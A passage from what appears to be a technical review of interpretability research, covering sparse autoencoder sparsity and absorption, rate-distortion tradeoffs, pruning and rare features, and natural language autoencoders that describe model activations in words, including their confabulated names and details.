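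Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend choosing the L0 at which the decoder directions overlap least, because latents that mix the same features tend to point in similar directions. In the artificial data, the overlap was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B, the recommended L0 matched the one that worked best for detecting concepts from a few latents. By this measure, most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

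A single L0 may not suit every concept, though. In the first-letter experiments, the best L0 differed between letters, and rare letters such as Z had their best latents at the lowest L0.

A well-chosen L0 may also reduce the harm from extra width. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in every larger SAE. Some general concepts lost their latents as the SAEs grew, then regained them at larger widths. In all three hierarchies tested (prefixes, geography and species), the two largest sizes recovered the most concepts at every level.

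This may be compatible with the finding that absorption gets worse with width, despite the apparent conflict. Peng and colleagues count a feature's activations as recovered when the F1 score is above some threshold. A latent that misses a tenth of a concept's cases but makes no other mistakes has an F1 of 0.95, so a general concept could count as recovered even with gaps.

### What clean latents cost

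Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, study these effects together. Their measure of distortion is squared error, and what they call rate is L0, not a number of bits. They add a third quantity, polysemanticity:

P = average over latents of (1 − highest cos²)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between a latent's direction and a concept's direction, and each latent uses the concept closest to it. A latent that points exactly along one concept scores 0, while one halfway between two perpendicular concepts scores 0.5. After absorption, the decoder in the "short" example has one latent of each kind, so its P is 0.25.

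This score depends on which concepts are on the list. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of inputs. Under that definition, "words starting with S, except *short*" would be a concept, so whether a latent is polysemantic depends on which concepts people have words for.

The first theorem from Mencattini and colleagues states that requiring cleaner latents can never lower the best achievable L0 at a given error, or the best error at a given L0. This is true by definition, because an extra requirement only removes options. Their second theorem concerns cases where the best SAE at some L0 mixes concepts and no clean SAE with the same L0 is as accurate. A clean SAE then needs a higher L0 to match it. That also follows almost directly from the premise, but the proof uses a more informative identity.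 For clean SAEs,

distortion + L0 = average number of concepts present

The identity assumes that concepts are either present or absent and that their directions are perpendicular and have length 1. It also assumes that the SAE has no constant terms and that each latent represents one whole concept and is active only when that concept is present. Each present concept then either activates a latent, which adds 1 to the number of active latents, or is missing from the reconstruction, which adds 1 to the squared error.

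In the "short" example, the sum of L0 and error is 0.11 for any clean SAE. With both latents, L0 is 0.11 and the error is zero. With only the general latent, L0 is 0.10 and the error is 0.01. Absorption gives an L0 of 0.10 with zero error, which is impossible for a clean SAE.

The identity also shows that a penalty on L0 does not favor dropping rare concepts before common ones. Omitting a concept present on a tenth of inputs lowers L0 by 0.1 and raises the error by 0.1. For a concept present on one in a million inputs, both changes are a millionth, so the error added per unit of reduction in L0 is the same. A limit on width does favor dropping rarer concepts first, because omitting any concept frees exactly one latent and omitting a rarer one adds less error.

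SAEs have constant terms, which can supply the average value of an omitted concept. This reduces the error a lot for a concept that is present half the time, but hardly at all for a rare one. So a penalty on active latents, if anything, slightly favours keeping rare concepts.

Mencattini and colleagues also work out when mixing reduces the error for three concepts and an SAE with two latents that can both be active at once. The best clean SAE omits the rarest concept, A. Mixing replaces the latent for a second concept, B, with one that is active only when A and B occur together. This reduces the error if A and B occur together more often than B occurs without A.

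For example, suppose A is present on 1.5% of inputs, B on 2%, and both together on 1.2%. Omitting A gives an error of 0.015. The merged latent misses the 0.3% of inputs with only A and the 0.8% with only B, so its error is lower, at 0.011. The code then represents A, but only in combination with B.

One theory predicts that merging depends on how often concepts occur together, not on whether they are correlated. Its condition favors merging two independent concepts that are each present 80% of the time. But *Feature Hedging* found no mixing between independent features, and found mixing when one feature accompanied another only 20% of the time. Different assumptions probably explain the disagreement. The SAEs in *Feature Hedging* could include a fraction of a concept in a latent and use the constant term for averages. Real SAEs can do the same, so correlation probably matters more in practice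 than the theory suggests.

Finally, Mencattini and colleagues used the tradeoff to test nine SAEBench metrics that researchers treat as signs of interpretability. If clean latents are costly, they reasoned, an SAE with a lower L0 and a lower error than another should be more polysemantic. They counted how often each metric gave the opposite ranking for pairs of Gemma SAEs. Random scores would do so half the time. The table shows five of the metrics for two types of SAE:

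| Metric | Opposite ranking, TopK SAEs | Opposite ranking, ReLU SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting concepts from a few latents | 35% | 71% |
| Feature splitting | 44% | 41% |
| Absorption | 48% | 77% |
| Removing unwanted knowledge | 76% | 79% |
| A language model's explanations of latents | 89% | 99% |

The introduction also mentions GPT-2, but the reported results are all for Gemma.

No metric clearly passed, but that does not prove the metrics are wrong. The theorem compares the best possible SAEs under different limits, while the test compares SAEs that people trained. One trained SAE could have fewer active latents, lower error and cleaner latents than another simply because it was wider or better trained.

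### Many latents for one common feature

The calculations so far treat each feature as a single direction, but some features may need more than one. For instance, a model could represent the time of day as a position on a circle, and a single latent can represent only part of a circle well. An SAE can keep reducing its error by covering the circle with more latents, each active on a shorter arc.

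In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) ask when this would use up latents that could have represented rare features. (A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent.) In their model, an SAE divides its latents among features to minimize the total loss. If every feature needs only one latent, the SAE represents the most common features, as in the previous section. If a feature's loss keeps falling as n^(−β) when it has n latents, extra latents for a common feature can reduce the total loss more than a first latent for a rare one.

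Suppose a circular feature is present on 10% of inputs, already has 100 latents, and has a β of 0.1. One more latent reduces the average loss by about 0.00006. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, a new latent for a one-direction feature that appears once in 16,000 inputs would reduce it by the same amount. The SAE should therefore add another latent for the circular feature before it represents any one-direction feature rarer than that.

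The overall effect depends on how quickly feature frequencies fall. If the ith most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), the waste becomes severe when β is less than α. In one simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

It is unclear whether this tiling happens in real models. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on several artificial shapes, and for some shapes the loss kept improving up to thousands of latents. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss stopped improving with fewer latents. If features in language models vary in strength like this, tiling may not be a serious problem. Nobody knows the true feature frequencies and shapes, which would be needed to estimate how common tiling is. One sign of it would be many latents with almost identical decoder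 directions.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) also describes SAEs as covering curved surfaces with flat patches. Its modified SAEs have lower reconstruction error and produce more consistent latents across training runs. That makes the patches more reliable, but it doesn't necessarily free latents for rare features.

### Counting bits instead of active latents

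L0 counts the active latents in an SAE but doesn't account for the total number available. Suppose every image shows one of 32 shapes in one of 32 colours. An SAE could use 64 latents, with one for the shape and one for the colour active on each image. Or it could use 1,024 latents, one for each combination such as "red triangle", and activate only one per image. The second option halves L0, but identifying the active latents takes ten bits in either case. Each latent is also active on only one image in 1,024 instead of one in 32, so it has far fewer training examples.

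Ayonrinde and Pearce (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argue that optimizing for sparsity and reconstruction alone favours extremely wide SAEs with very few active latents. They instead propose using description length, which measures how concisely one can communicate the code. On handwritten digits, this criterion favoured latents for substantial line segments over those for memorized digits or tiny fragments.

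Description length also changes the case for absorption. The calculation below compares the average number of bits needed to record whether the latents for "starts with S" and "short" are active:

| Code | Average bits |
|---|---|
| Clean latents, recorded separately | 0.550 |
| Latents after absorption, recorded separately | 0.517 |
| Clean latents, recording "short" only when "starts with S" is active | 0.516 |

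If the code records each latent separately, absorption still saves about 6%. The saving disappears if the code uses the fact that "short" implies "starts with S". This fits Ayonrinde and Pearce's suggestion that hierarchical SAEs could give more concise descriptions. They also want each latent to be understandable on its own. Absorption prevents this because an inactive "starts with S" latent is ambiguous until one checks the "short" latent.

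## Whether small and pruned networks lose rare cases first

A rate penalty, a cap on active latents and a narrow layer all limit the code for each input. A network also has a limited number of weights, which store what it has learned from all its training data. This limit affects rare information much more severely, because a stored fact always takes up room in the weights, even if it is useful on only one input in a million.

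Language models trained from scratch don't learn facts that are too rare for the model's size. The evidence is less clear for pruning, which shrinks a network by setting some of its weights to zero. Pruning mostly changes a network's answers on difficult or ambiguous inputs. A 2026 study reports that rare features survive pruning better than common ones, but the way it compared features could explain that result.

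### The price of storing a fact

Suppose a language model has to name the city where a certain person was born, out of 256 equally likely cities. Storing the answer takes 8 bits of capacity and saves 8 bits of prediction loss each time the question comes up. If the question has frequency f, the average saving is f bits of loss for each bit stored. A fact 500 times rarer is therefore worth 500 times less per bit, whereas in the section on Gaussian signals, a feature 500 times rarer was worth only about three times less.

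*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's capacity as the mutual information between the trained model and the distribution of its training data. This is roughly how much someone could learn about the data by studying the weights. N weights of b bits each can hold at most bN bits. The paper cites earlier experiments that found about 2 bits per weight in practice. At that rate, a model with 70 million weights could hold about 18 megabytes.

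### A threshold for learning facts

Gu and colleagues invented biographies that gave each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. They mixed the biographies into ordinary web text, trained language models on the mixture, and tested whether the models could complete sentences about each person.

A model with 70 million weights, trained on text that included 320,000 biographies, got almost nothing right when the biographies made up 25% of the text or less. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million weights and 1.28 million biographies stayed near zero up to 30%, then reached 80% accuracy at 40%. Even when biographies of 320,000 people make up a quarter of the text, each person accounts for only about one token in 1.3 million.

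Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack, who should choose the items with the highest value per unit of weight. Suppose that web text contributes A/M^α to the loss when the model devotes a capacity of M to it. One more bit for web text then reduces the loss by about

αA / M^(α+1)

The first bits a model uses for web text are worth far more than bits used for biographies, because they capture patterns that occur everywhere. The value of each further bit declines, and once it falls to f, the frequency of each biographical fact, storing the facts becomes the better use of capacity. The facts all have the same value per bit, so an ideal model would store every one of them before returning to web text. A model whose capacity ran out just before the value fell to f would store none of the facts, even if it had room for them all.

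Setting the two values equal gives the threshold frequency for a fact:

f ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

They estimated α at 0.283 from the loss on web text, so doubling a model's size should let it learn facts about 2.4 times rarer. To test this, they trained models of several sizes on 10,000 biographies that appeared at widely varying frequencies. The threshold was inversely proportional to size raised to the power 1.15, fairly close to the predicted 1.28. They found a similar relationship within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, using monthly Wikipedia page views as a substitute for frequency, although the slope varied between families.

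A shortage of examples does not explain the failures. With biographies at 20% of the text, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model 16 times longer, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and its accuracy was still near zero. But the theory describes an ideal, fully trained model, and no experiment can rule out that the real one would eventually learn the biographies. As the share of biographies fell, the training needed to reach 40% accuracy seemed to grow exponentially or faster.

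The theory also predicts that a model can learn more facts from less data. When the researchers kept 56% of the 1.28 million biographies and repeated those more often, the larger model's accuracy rose from near zero to 40%, but it stayed near zero when they kept 62.5%.

Facts in real text vary in frequency and difficulty, so each would cross its own threshold and overall knowledge could grow smoothly. The theory also treats the facts as unrelated. A rule such as "people with Icelandic names were mostly born in Iceland" helps with many rare facts, so it can be worth storing even if none of those facts is worth storing individually.

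### What pruned image classifiers get wrong

Pruning starts with a larger network and removes weights by a simple rule, such as smallest first. The resulting network may not be the best one of its size, so the knapsack argument does not apply directly.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, pruned image classifiers gradually during training. Their main dataset was ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and compared them with 30 unpruned ones:

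| Weights removed | Average accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change | Images with a changed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

The third column gives the number of classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than average. Among these classes, the average loss was much larger than the average gain. The last column gives the number of images for which the pruned networks' most common prediction differed from the unpruned networks'. At 90% pruning, these images made up about 10% of the test set, although accuracy had fallen by only 4 percentage points.

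The evidence is thin at light levels of pruning. Hooker and colleagues used a significance level of 5%, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass the test by chance, and the 68 that passed at light pruning are not many more. Chance cannot account for the 637 that passed at heavier pruning.

The images whose predictions changed after pruning were already hard for unpruned networks, which classified only 40% of them correctly. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of 1,230 images, without telling them which predictions had changed. Classification involved telling similar classes apart, such as two kinds of crab, for 44% of the images with changed predictions and 9% of the others. Images with changed predictions also more often showed several objects (59% versus 40%) and had a wrong or inadequate label (20% versus 9%).

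These properties make an image difficult or ambiguous, but not necessarily rare. Most ImageNet classes are also similar in size, so the classes that lost the most accuracy were probably not rare. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labelled attributes, provides better evidence about rarity. Uncommon attributes were over-represented among the images whose predicted labels changed after pruning. Hooker and colleagues infer that unpruned networks use most of their capacity for unusual examples.

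That may be true, but almost any change to a network can change its prediction for an image on the border between two classes. Storing the weights at 16 bits instead of 32 lowered accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points, yet changed the predictions for 2,019 images.

Hooker and colleagues also conclude that rounding weights does less uneven damage than removing them, but that depends on whether the methods are compared by compression or by accuracy. Rounding to 8 bits saves three quarters of the storage and significantly affected 119 or 144 classes, depending on the method, while removing 70% of the weights affected 372. But the rounding method that affected 119 classes had the same accuracy as removing 30% of the weights, which affected only 68.

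### Pruned language models

Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on text in *As easy as PIE*. They applied eight pruning methods to BERT, an early transformer, and to a BiLSTM, an older type of network. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With the method that generally preserved accuracy best, removing half of BERT's weights changed the majority prediction on 5% of test examples, and removing 90% changed it on 13%.

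Accuracy fell much more on the changed examples than overall. This is largely true by definition, because accuracy cannot fall on examples where the majority vote stays the same. The changed examples tended to be longer texts with more difficult words. In two collections of documents sorted by topic, they occurred in both rare and common topics, roughly in proportion to each topic's size, except in the most common topics.

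So the difficulty of a text seems to have mattered more than how common its topic was. But topic is a crude measure of rarity, because a document on a common topic can still depend on an obscure fact.

Pruning also makes larger language models lose some abilities before others. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) compares ten models and reports that almost all of them collapsed at question answering once pruning exceeded 40–50%, while their language modelling declined less abruptly. Losing rare facts could contribute to the collapse, but the comparison doesn't separate questions about rare facts from questions about common ones.

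### A report that rare features survive better

In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) found the opposite of what the knapsack argument suggests. They pruned three small language models without retraining them, using magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, and Wanda, which also considers how large each weight's input usually is. They then trained new SAEs on the hidden states of the original and pruned models.

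A latent "survived" if it and a latent in the other SAE were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between their decoder directions. Borobia and colleagues divided the original SAE's latents into fifths by how often they were active. The table shows some of the results, along with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a model is choosing between:

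| Model and pruning | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rarest fifth surviving | Most frequent fifth surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 30% | 17.7 | 20.9 | 95.7% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, magnitude, 50% | 17.7 | 2,583 | 77.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude, 30% | 64.2 | 333 | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 30% | 64.2 | 822 | 85.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 50% | 64.2 | 34,020 | 65.2% | 0.6% |

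In 11 of 17 conditions, survival fell at every step from the rarest fifth of features to the most frequent. Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features are more vulnerable because they depend on weights that many features share, while rare features depend on more separate sets of weights.

But "survival" here means that two SAEs have similar decoder directions, which has little connection with how well the models work. After 50% Wanda pruning, Gemma 3 1B predicted text worse than a model using only overall token frequencies would, yet 65% of its rarest latents counted as survivors. Llama 3.2 1B with 30% Wanda pruning was almost as good as the original, but more than 40% of its most frequent latents had no match. Losing that many common features should have done far more damage, so the two SAEs had probably divided up the same information differently. In Gemma 3 1B at 30% pruning,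 Wanda raised perplexity more than magnitude pruning did but left more latents with a match, 67% against 52%.

Borobia and colleagues also tested whether surviving latents mattered more to the model's output. They passed a hidden state through the SAE, set one latent to zero and put the reconstruction back into the model. In the unpruned Gemma 3 1B, the output changed by an average KL divergence of 0.695 for the 100 best-matched latents and 0.696 for the 100 worst-matched. The largest difference between the two groups in any model was 1.2%, so they concluded that survival does not predict importance.

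This test may not have been able to detect a difference. The SAE left 37% of the variance unexplained, so inserting its reconstruction would alter the output even if no latent were changed. Only 64 of its 9,216 latents were active at once, so setting any given one to zero would usually have no effect. Both averages may therefore mainly measure the reconstruction error.

A more direct approach is to keep the original SAE and test it on the pruned model. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, did this with four models. In the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, removing the half of the weights with the smallest magnitudes lowered a standard score for how well the reconstructions preserve the model's predictions only from 0.99 to 0.96. But a score for removing unwanted correlations by switching off latents fell from 0.30 to 0.13. Pruning with Wanda lowered it only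 to 0.24. So an SAE's latents can become much less useful for editing a model even when its reconstructions still preserve the model's predictions well. Gupte and colleagues did not compare rare latents with frequent ones, so their results don't show whether rarity matters.

### A possible shared starting point

When Borobia and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same model from different random seeds, between 1.1% and 3.9% of the latents matched. 50–80% matched between the original and lightly pruned models. They took this gap as evidence that they were measuring effects of pruning rather than random variation between SAEs.

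The gap suggests a problem. Pruning changes the model, so it should make two SAEs less alike, but the SAEs in the pruning comparisons were twenty times more alike than the others. They must have shared something that the others didn't, most likely the random seed. The paper used seed 0 as the reference for comparisons between conditions, which suggests that both SAEs started from the same random weights, though this isn't stated explicitly.

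If the two SAEs started from the same weights, rare latents could match without any feature having survived. A latent that is seldom active gets few useful updates, as the section on Claude 3 Sonnet explained, so it and its counterpart in the other SAE could both end training close to where they began. Suppose each has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with their shared starting direction and has otherwise moved at random. Their similarity to each other is then about 0.85², or 0.72, which passes the threshold for a match. Two unrelated directions in Gemma 3 1B's 1,152 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.03. Frequent latents would move further, in directions that depend on the details of each model's activity, and would match less often.

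Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can perform well even when their decoder directions stay close to their random starting points. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) noticed that the training loss levels off while the directions are still near those points. They then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, requiring every direction to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point. One such SAE explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% without the restriction.

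Korznikov and colleagues also found that SAEs recovered almost none of the rare features in artificial data whose features varied widely in frequency. The type of SAE that Borobia and colleagues used did best, but recovered only 43% of all the features. An SAE's rarest latents may therefore not represent real features of the model.

Other researchers have found far more agreement between seeds:

| Study | Latents per SAE | Latents that match across seeds |
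|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 4,096 | 87% |
| Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) | 16,384 | About 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose (2026), Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |
| Borobia and colleagues | 9,216–18,432 | 1.1–3.9% |

Training is a more likely reason for the low figure in the last row than the differences in matching rules, since the two studies in the middle of the table each tried a second rule and got nearly the same answer. Borobia and colleagues trained their SAEs on 1.5 million tokens, which they reused many times, so the training data held only about 15 distinct examples of anything that occurs once in 100,000 tokens. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion tokens for their Pythia SAEs and found that longer training increased agreement. If Borobia and colleagues'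 latents barely moved from their random starting values, that would explain both the very low agreement between SAEs with different seeds and the high agreement between SAEs with the same seed.

Rare latents also tend to lack a match in SAEs trained with different seeds. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. Latents that reappeared in almost every run were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for those that reappeared in almost none. Paulo and Belrose also found that the rarest latents had no counterpart in any of eight other SAEs, although many fairly frequent latents lacked one too.

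A shared seed probably misled one team that matched latents between neighbouring layers using the Gemma Scope SAEs. Gemma Scope's developers told Paulo and Belrose that they had started every SAE in the collection from the same seed, and Paulo and Belrose think the team's success probably depended on this.

Still, a shared start is only a possible explanation. In Gemma 3 1B, the share of matching latents fell from 73% at 20% magnitude pruning to 1% at 60%. A shared start is compatible with this drop, because pruning changes which latents are active and how far they move, but it does not predict how fast the matches should disappear. Borobia and colleagues also reset inactive latents during training, which could have moved some of the rarest ones away from their starting points.

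A simple check would be to measure how far each latent moved from its initial direction. If excluding the latents that hardly moved removed the rare latents' advantage, the starting point would be the likely cause. Another control would be to train SAEs from the same seed on the original model and on a model with random weights. The random model has no learned features, so a match between the two SAEs could not mean that a learned feature had survived.

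Using different seeds for the original and pruned models would remove the problem altogether, but the SAEs would first need enough training to agree across seeds without pruning. A baseline match rate of 1–4% would leave little room for pruning to lower it.

Researchers could also test without SAEs whether pruned networks lose rare cases first. They could take questions that a model answers correctly before pruning, group them by how often the relevant fact appears in its training data, and see which groups it starts to get wrong first. The groups would have to be equally difficult, since pruning seems to affect hard cases whether or not they are rare.

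## Describing activations in words: natural language autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can represent a concept clearly only if it has a latent for that concept. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has no fixed list of concepts. One language model describes a hidden state in a short passage of English, and a second model tries to rebuild the hidden state from the passage alone. The passages usually get the subject of a text right but often get names and quotations wrong. Limited capacity explains only part of this, because an optimal code without room for a detail would omit it rather than supply a false one.

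### From an activation to text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses "activation" to mean a whole hidden state, which is a list of numbers, rather than the strength of a single latent as in the sections on SAEs. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, and both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a prompt asking for a description, with the activation h inserted where the numbers for a word would normally go, and writes a passage z. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h. It reads z, and a learned linear map with a constant term turns its last hidden state into ĥ(z), an estimate of h.

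Training rescales every activation to length 1 and minimizes the average of

‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

This loss does not require the passage to be readable or true. An untrained verbaliser produces nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on summaries of text. They had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize snippets, focusing on what a language model would most need to predict the next words. The verbaliser learned to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. After this stage, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) was about 0.3 to 0.4.

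Reinforcement learning then improved the verbaliser. The verbaliser wrote several passages for each activation. Passages that gave the reconstructor a lower squared error received a higher reward, and training made them more likely. The reconstructor trained on the same passages. FVE grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps and reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The passages are under 500 tokens long. Without a length limit, the verbaliser could copy the whole input, and the reconstructor, which has the same layers as the original model, could recompute the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on inputs longer than the passages, so the verbaliser cannot copy everything, although it sometimes quotes the input.

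A further penalty keeps the verbaliser's style close to what it was after the warm start. This penalty is a KL divergence, as in a beta-VAE, but it does not limit the rate, because its reference is the warm-started verbaliser, which also receives the activation.

The length limit does cap the rate. The published verbaliser for Qwen2.5-7B writes at most 150 tokens (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026, *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*). With a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, 150 tokens can hold no more than 2,600 bits, and readable English holds far less. An activation in this model has 3,584 numbers. If these were independent Gaussian components with equal variances, an FVE of 0.75 would take one bit for each, or 3,584 bits. The published NLAs reach about that FVE with fewer bits, so the activations must be much more predictable than independent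 components would be, probably because most of their variance lies in relatively few directions.

The verbaliser also chooses its words partly at random, so two passages for the same activation differ in ways that don't increase the rate.

The two models could have developed a private code. In early runs without a warm start, some passages turned into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for such a code in the final NLAs by paraphrasing the passages, shuffling their parts or translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor relied mostly on the words' meaning.

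### Right themes, wrong names

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text to test which claims in its passages were true. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted and checked every claim the passages made about the text. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA correctly identified the Joseon dynasty as the subject but also cited a specific historical source that the text did not mention. Across the texts, claims about themes were right more often than claims about names, quotations and other specific details. Most false claims, which the researchers call confabulations, were at least related to the text.

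They then deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but relevant claims worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. These differences were clear only on average, so the test is a weak guide to whether any single claim is true. Claims were also more likely to be true if they recurred in the passages for several neighbouring tokens, as one would expect if many of the false details were random.

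A small calculation shows why the loss does so little to correct a wrong name. Suppose the themes of a text account for 69% of the variance in its activations and a king's name for another 1%. Leaving out the name then lowers the FVE only from 0.70 to 0.69. If different names shift the activation equally far in perpendicular directions, a wrong name lowers the FVE to 0.68 when the reconstructor treats the name as correct. But if the reconstructor has learned that names are right only 30% of the time, its best estimate shifts only 30% as far.

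| What the passage contains | FVE if the reconstructor trusts names fully | FVE if it shifts 30% as far |
|---|---|---|
| The right name | 0.700 | 0.695 |
| No name | 0.690 | 0.690 |
| A wrong name | 0.680 | 0.689 |
| A guess that is right 30% of the time | 0.686 | 0.691 |

With the more cautious reconstructor, guessing a name scores slightly better on average than leaving it out. Adding "possibly" to every name would not improve the score, because the reconstructor already gives every name less weight. So the reward can be higher for a confident guess than for an omission, even when most guesses are wrong. These score differences are also hard to learn from, because they are tiny compared with the difference between passages that get the theme right and those that don't.

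The calculation counts a wrong name purely as an error, but naming the wrong king from the right dynasty may still help the reconstructor by confirming the dynasty. That would explain why relevant false claims were more useful to the reconstructor than unrelated ones.

### Coarse before fine, with false detail

Natural language autoencoders get themes right before names, which resembles the dSprites experiment, where a limited code transmitted a shape's position before its outline. A theme probably accounts for more of the variance in the activations than a name does.

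Still, a name takes only a few tokens, so a passage of several hundred has room for it. A code with no bits left for the name would leave it blank, much as a VAE blurs details it cannot transmit.

The false detail more likely comes from the requirement to write realistic text. In the section on Gaussian signals, a decoder whose output had to resemble the originals produced random variation in any component it had no information about. A verbaliser has a similar problem. The model that wrote the warm-start summaries had the full text and was invited to include specific examples from it. The verbaliser had only one activation, so in learning to imitate the summaries, it learned to write names and quotations that it often couldn't recover from that activation. The verbaliser also began as an ordinary language model, and such models tend to fill gaps with plausible detail.

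*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the two effects seem to combine. The source text read "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The explanation correctly indicated that the text was giving someone's real name, but it gave that name first as Kristopher Ellis, then as Scott Gellell, and then as Tracy Ellzell. "Ellzell" ends in the same four letters as "Grizzell", so some information about the spelling may have survived.

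### More training, more false claims

If limited capacity were the main cause of false claims, they should become less common as reconstruction improves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, and the rate rose.

A language model divided each passage into separate claims and compared them with the source text. The table gives the share of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support. The last column is for Flow-NLA, a modified method.

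| Model under study | Published NLA | Repeated training | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | – | – |

A passage might correctly report a word that the model was about to produce, even though the source text doesn't support that claim. So these figures don't mean that three quarters of what the passages convey about the model is false.

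The passages also became more informative about their particular texts. Lek and colleagues tested this with pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge answered a question about one text using either that text's passage or the other text's passage. The gap between the two passages in the log-probability of the right answer grew from about 0.6–1.1 nats after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 nats within a few hundred training steps. As the FVE rose, the passages conveyed finer distinctions, as rate-distortion theory would suggest, but they also made more unsupported claims.

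Lek and colleagues report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between the FVE and an index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects. Any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate, so these correlations alone don't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation.

They also found that the loss can fail to reward informative passages. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A passage that limits it to east or west conveys one bit. But the average of east and west is zero, as is the average of all four, so the reconstructor's best estimate stays at zero and the passage earns no reward. Flow-NLA adds noise to the activation and rewards passages that help the reconstructor remove it. The east-or-west passage now helps, because it lets the reconstructor rule out north even when the noisy activation points partly north.

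Flow-NLA produced fewer unsupported claims while keeping most of the gains in usefulness, but most of its claims were still unsupported. Predictions of whether the model would answer or refuse got slightly worse on two of the three models. Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the runs limit how much of the improvement they can attribute to the new reward.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded factual accuracy directly. For the last 50 steps of training, a language model judged the verbaliser's claims, and the verbaliser gained reward for true ones and lost it for false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, with little harm on most other tests. When they used this reward throughout training, the passages became vague and full of hedges, which is a way to avoid false details by giving hardly any.

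### When better reconstruction stops helping

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the information that improves reconstruction is what an auditor needs. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps, using four versions of the method and three random seeds for each. Every test score improved over the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the passages got worse at revealing when a book was written and which technique the model might have used on a mathematics problem. They got better at revealing a word that the model had learned to conceal. Scores for estimating a blogger's age, and for telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, stayed roughly flat.

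Bazzani and Mossing give three reasons why useful information might be missing from a description. The activation may not contain it. The activation may contain it, but it may contribute so little to reconstruction that other information displaces it. Or reporting it may increase the reward, but the verbaliser has not yet learned to do so. They suspect displacement with the books and the mathematics problems. In information bottleneck terms, the auditor's target Y differs from what squared error measures, so a better score on one can mean a worse score on the other.

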